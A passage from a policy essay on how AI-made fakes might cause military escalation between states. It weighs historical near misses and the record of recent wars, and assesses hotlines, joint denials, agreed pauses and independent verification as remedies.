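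The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) presents Russia's "dirty bomb" allegation of October 2022 as a near miss of this sort. In an article it summarises, Polina Sinovets argues that the campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia. The public record is also consistent with a milder reading, because Western governments rejected the allegation within a day and Ukraine let inspectors in. Knowing Moscow's intentions would settle the question, but they are not public.

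### Units that act before their capital does

The last premise can hold without a leader's involvement. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal a few days before, but the explanation apparently never reached the crew. According to one man on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready, before other officers talked him out of it. Historians dispute how close he came to firing.

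The hypothetical patrol-boat captain who fires on a helicopter is in a similar position. He has incomplete information, a weapon and a duty to protect his crew, and his headquarters may be unable to reach him. A fake can also appear to come from his headquarters. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* lists falsified orders among the uses of deepfakes in war.

Kempkey and colleagues attribute the Cold War's record of containing crises partly to the loose ties between great powers and the smaller forces they backed, which let a patron disown or restrain a client before the other side had to respond. They also credit direct communication between the superpowers, decision times measured in hours, and shared knowledge of each other's nuclear red lines. They argue that AI strains most of these safeguards by speeding up decisions and making it harder to deny responsibility.

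A local clash must grow before it matters to a national government. Armed forces have fired on each other by mistake many times without starting a wider war, usually because both governments preferred to call it an accident. They can do the same after a clash caused by fabricated evidence, as long as the correction arrives before the second or third exchange of fire.

### What the quiet record proves

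Sceptics can point to the wars of 2025 and 2026, which produced thousands of fakes, some with millions of views, but no documented case in which one caused a government to escalate. This evidence rules out the strongest version of the argument, that convincing fakes regularly push states into war.

If five recent crises were full of fakes and none escalated because of one, that would be weaker evidence against a rare failure than against a common one. If the true chance of such an escalation were one in two per crisis, all five would avoid it only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent if the chance were one in twenty. The parties to these wars were also already fighting, so a fake was less able to make things worse than it would have been in a tense standoff. And governments don't publish their reasons for ordering a strike. The public learned about the Chinese ship only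 because people talked to CNN months later.

Slovic and Lin write that ordinary human fallibility, amplified by machines, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Their argument holds even if fakes rarely succeed, because a single failure between nuclear states could kill millions. With the invented chances from earlier, a decade with ten crises would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of at least one escalation through false evidence in calm conditions, and about 24 per cent in tense ones. Most of these escalations would stop far short of nuclear use. The gap between the two figures matters more than either figure, because nobody knows which set of chances is closer to the truth.

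*AI Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a policy memo, warns that hostile groups can also use AI to flood information channels with fakes during an emergency. This partly supports the sceptics' case, because leaders who see many fakes every day learn to distrust new ones. But those leaders may also hesitate over a genuine warning, and a government that has little time to respond to a real attack may consider that worse than an occasional false alarm.

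### Remedies

Four measures come up most often, and each acts on a different part of the chain.

| Remedy | What it can change | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between the parties | A leader can ask before believing, and hear a denial within minutes | Nobody answers, or the caller assumes the answer is a lie |
| Prepared joint denial | Both publics hear the same correction from a source they trust | One side gains from the fake and won't sign |
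| Agreed pause | The correction has time to arrive before anyone uses force | A country that fears a first strike won't wait |
| Independent verification | People who distrust both sides have something to believe | Inspectors need access and usually days |

Hotlines have the longest record. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Moscow might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the Arab-Israeli war. The line carries text, not voices, so a cloned voice would be of little use to a forger.

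A hotline helps only if officials are willing to use it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain itself publicly. Pakistan held back, probably more because the missile had no warhead than because of any procedure. Official calls can also spread falsehoods, as when Russia's defence minister made the dirty-bomb allegation by telephone. Witze stresses in *How to avoid nuclear war in an era of AI and misinformation*, a feature in Nature, that nuclear deterrence now involves more than two players, so a line between two capitals may leave out a third country that has seen the same fake.

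A private call doesn't calm the public either. To do that, the two governments would have to deny the event together, using wording and officials they had agreed on beforehand. Suppose the hostile viewer's own government would confirm the miss 60 per cent of the time if the ship was unharmed, but only 2 per cent of the time if it had been hit. Its confirmation would lower the viewer's belief that a missile hit the carrier from 90 per cent to 23, whereas the secretive navy's denial alone lowered it only to 89. However, the government whose denial would be most persuasive is often the one that spread the fake, as with Iran's claim about the Lincoln. Joint denials are better suited to forgeries by outsiders, such as a website like AWD News or a group that wants two states to fight.

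No two governments seem to have agreed to this kind of pause, which might commit both sides not to use force for twelve hours on the basis of a recording alone. If the promise were wider, an attacker could call footage of its own real strike a fake and use the twelve hours to strike again, so the pause should not cover attacks that the victim's own forces can see or detect. Without a treaty, governments could adopt a weaker version in which ministers make no public threats until someone has contacted the other side. That would have prevented the 2016 exchange, and it keeps audience costs from building up while a claim is still in doubt.

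Independent verification is the hardest safeguard to set up during a crisis, but Russia and the United States once did something close to it. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, when both feared that the date change would disrupt their computers, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched American early-warning data. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for the same purpose, but it never opened. A shared centre would help against a false report of a missile launch, but not against fabricated evidence of a massacre.

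All four remedies act on governments, which must then pass the information to the people with weapons or sensors. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia about the plan weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before they established that the rocket was heading out to sea.
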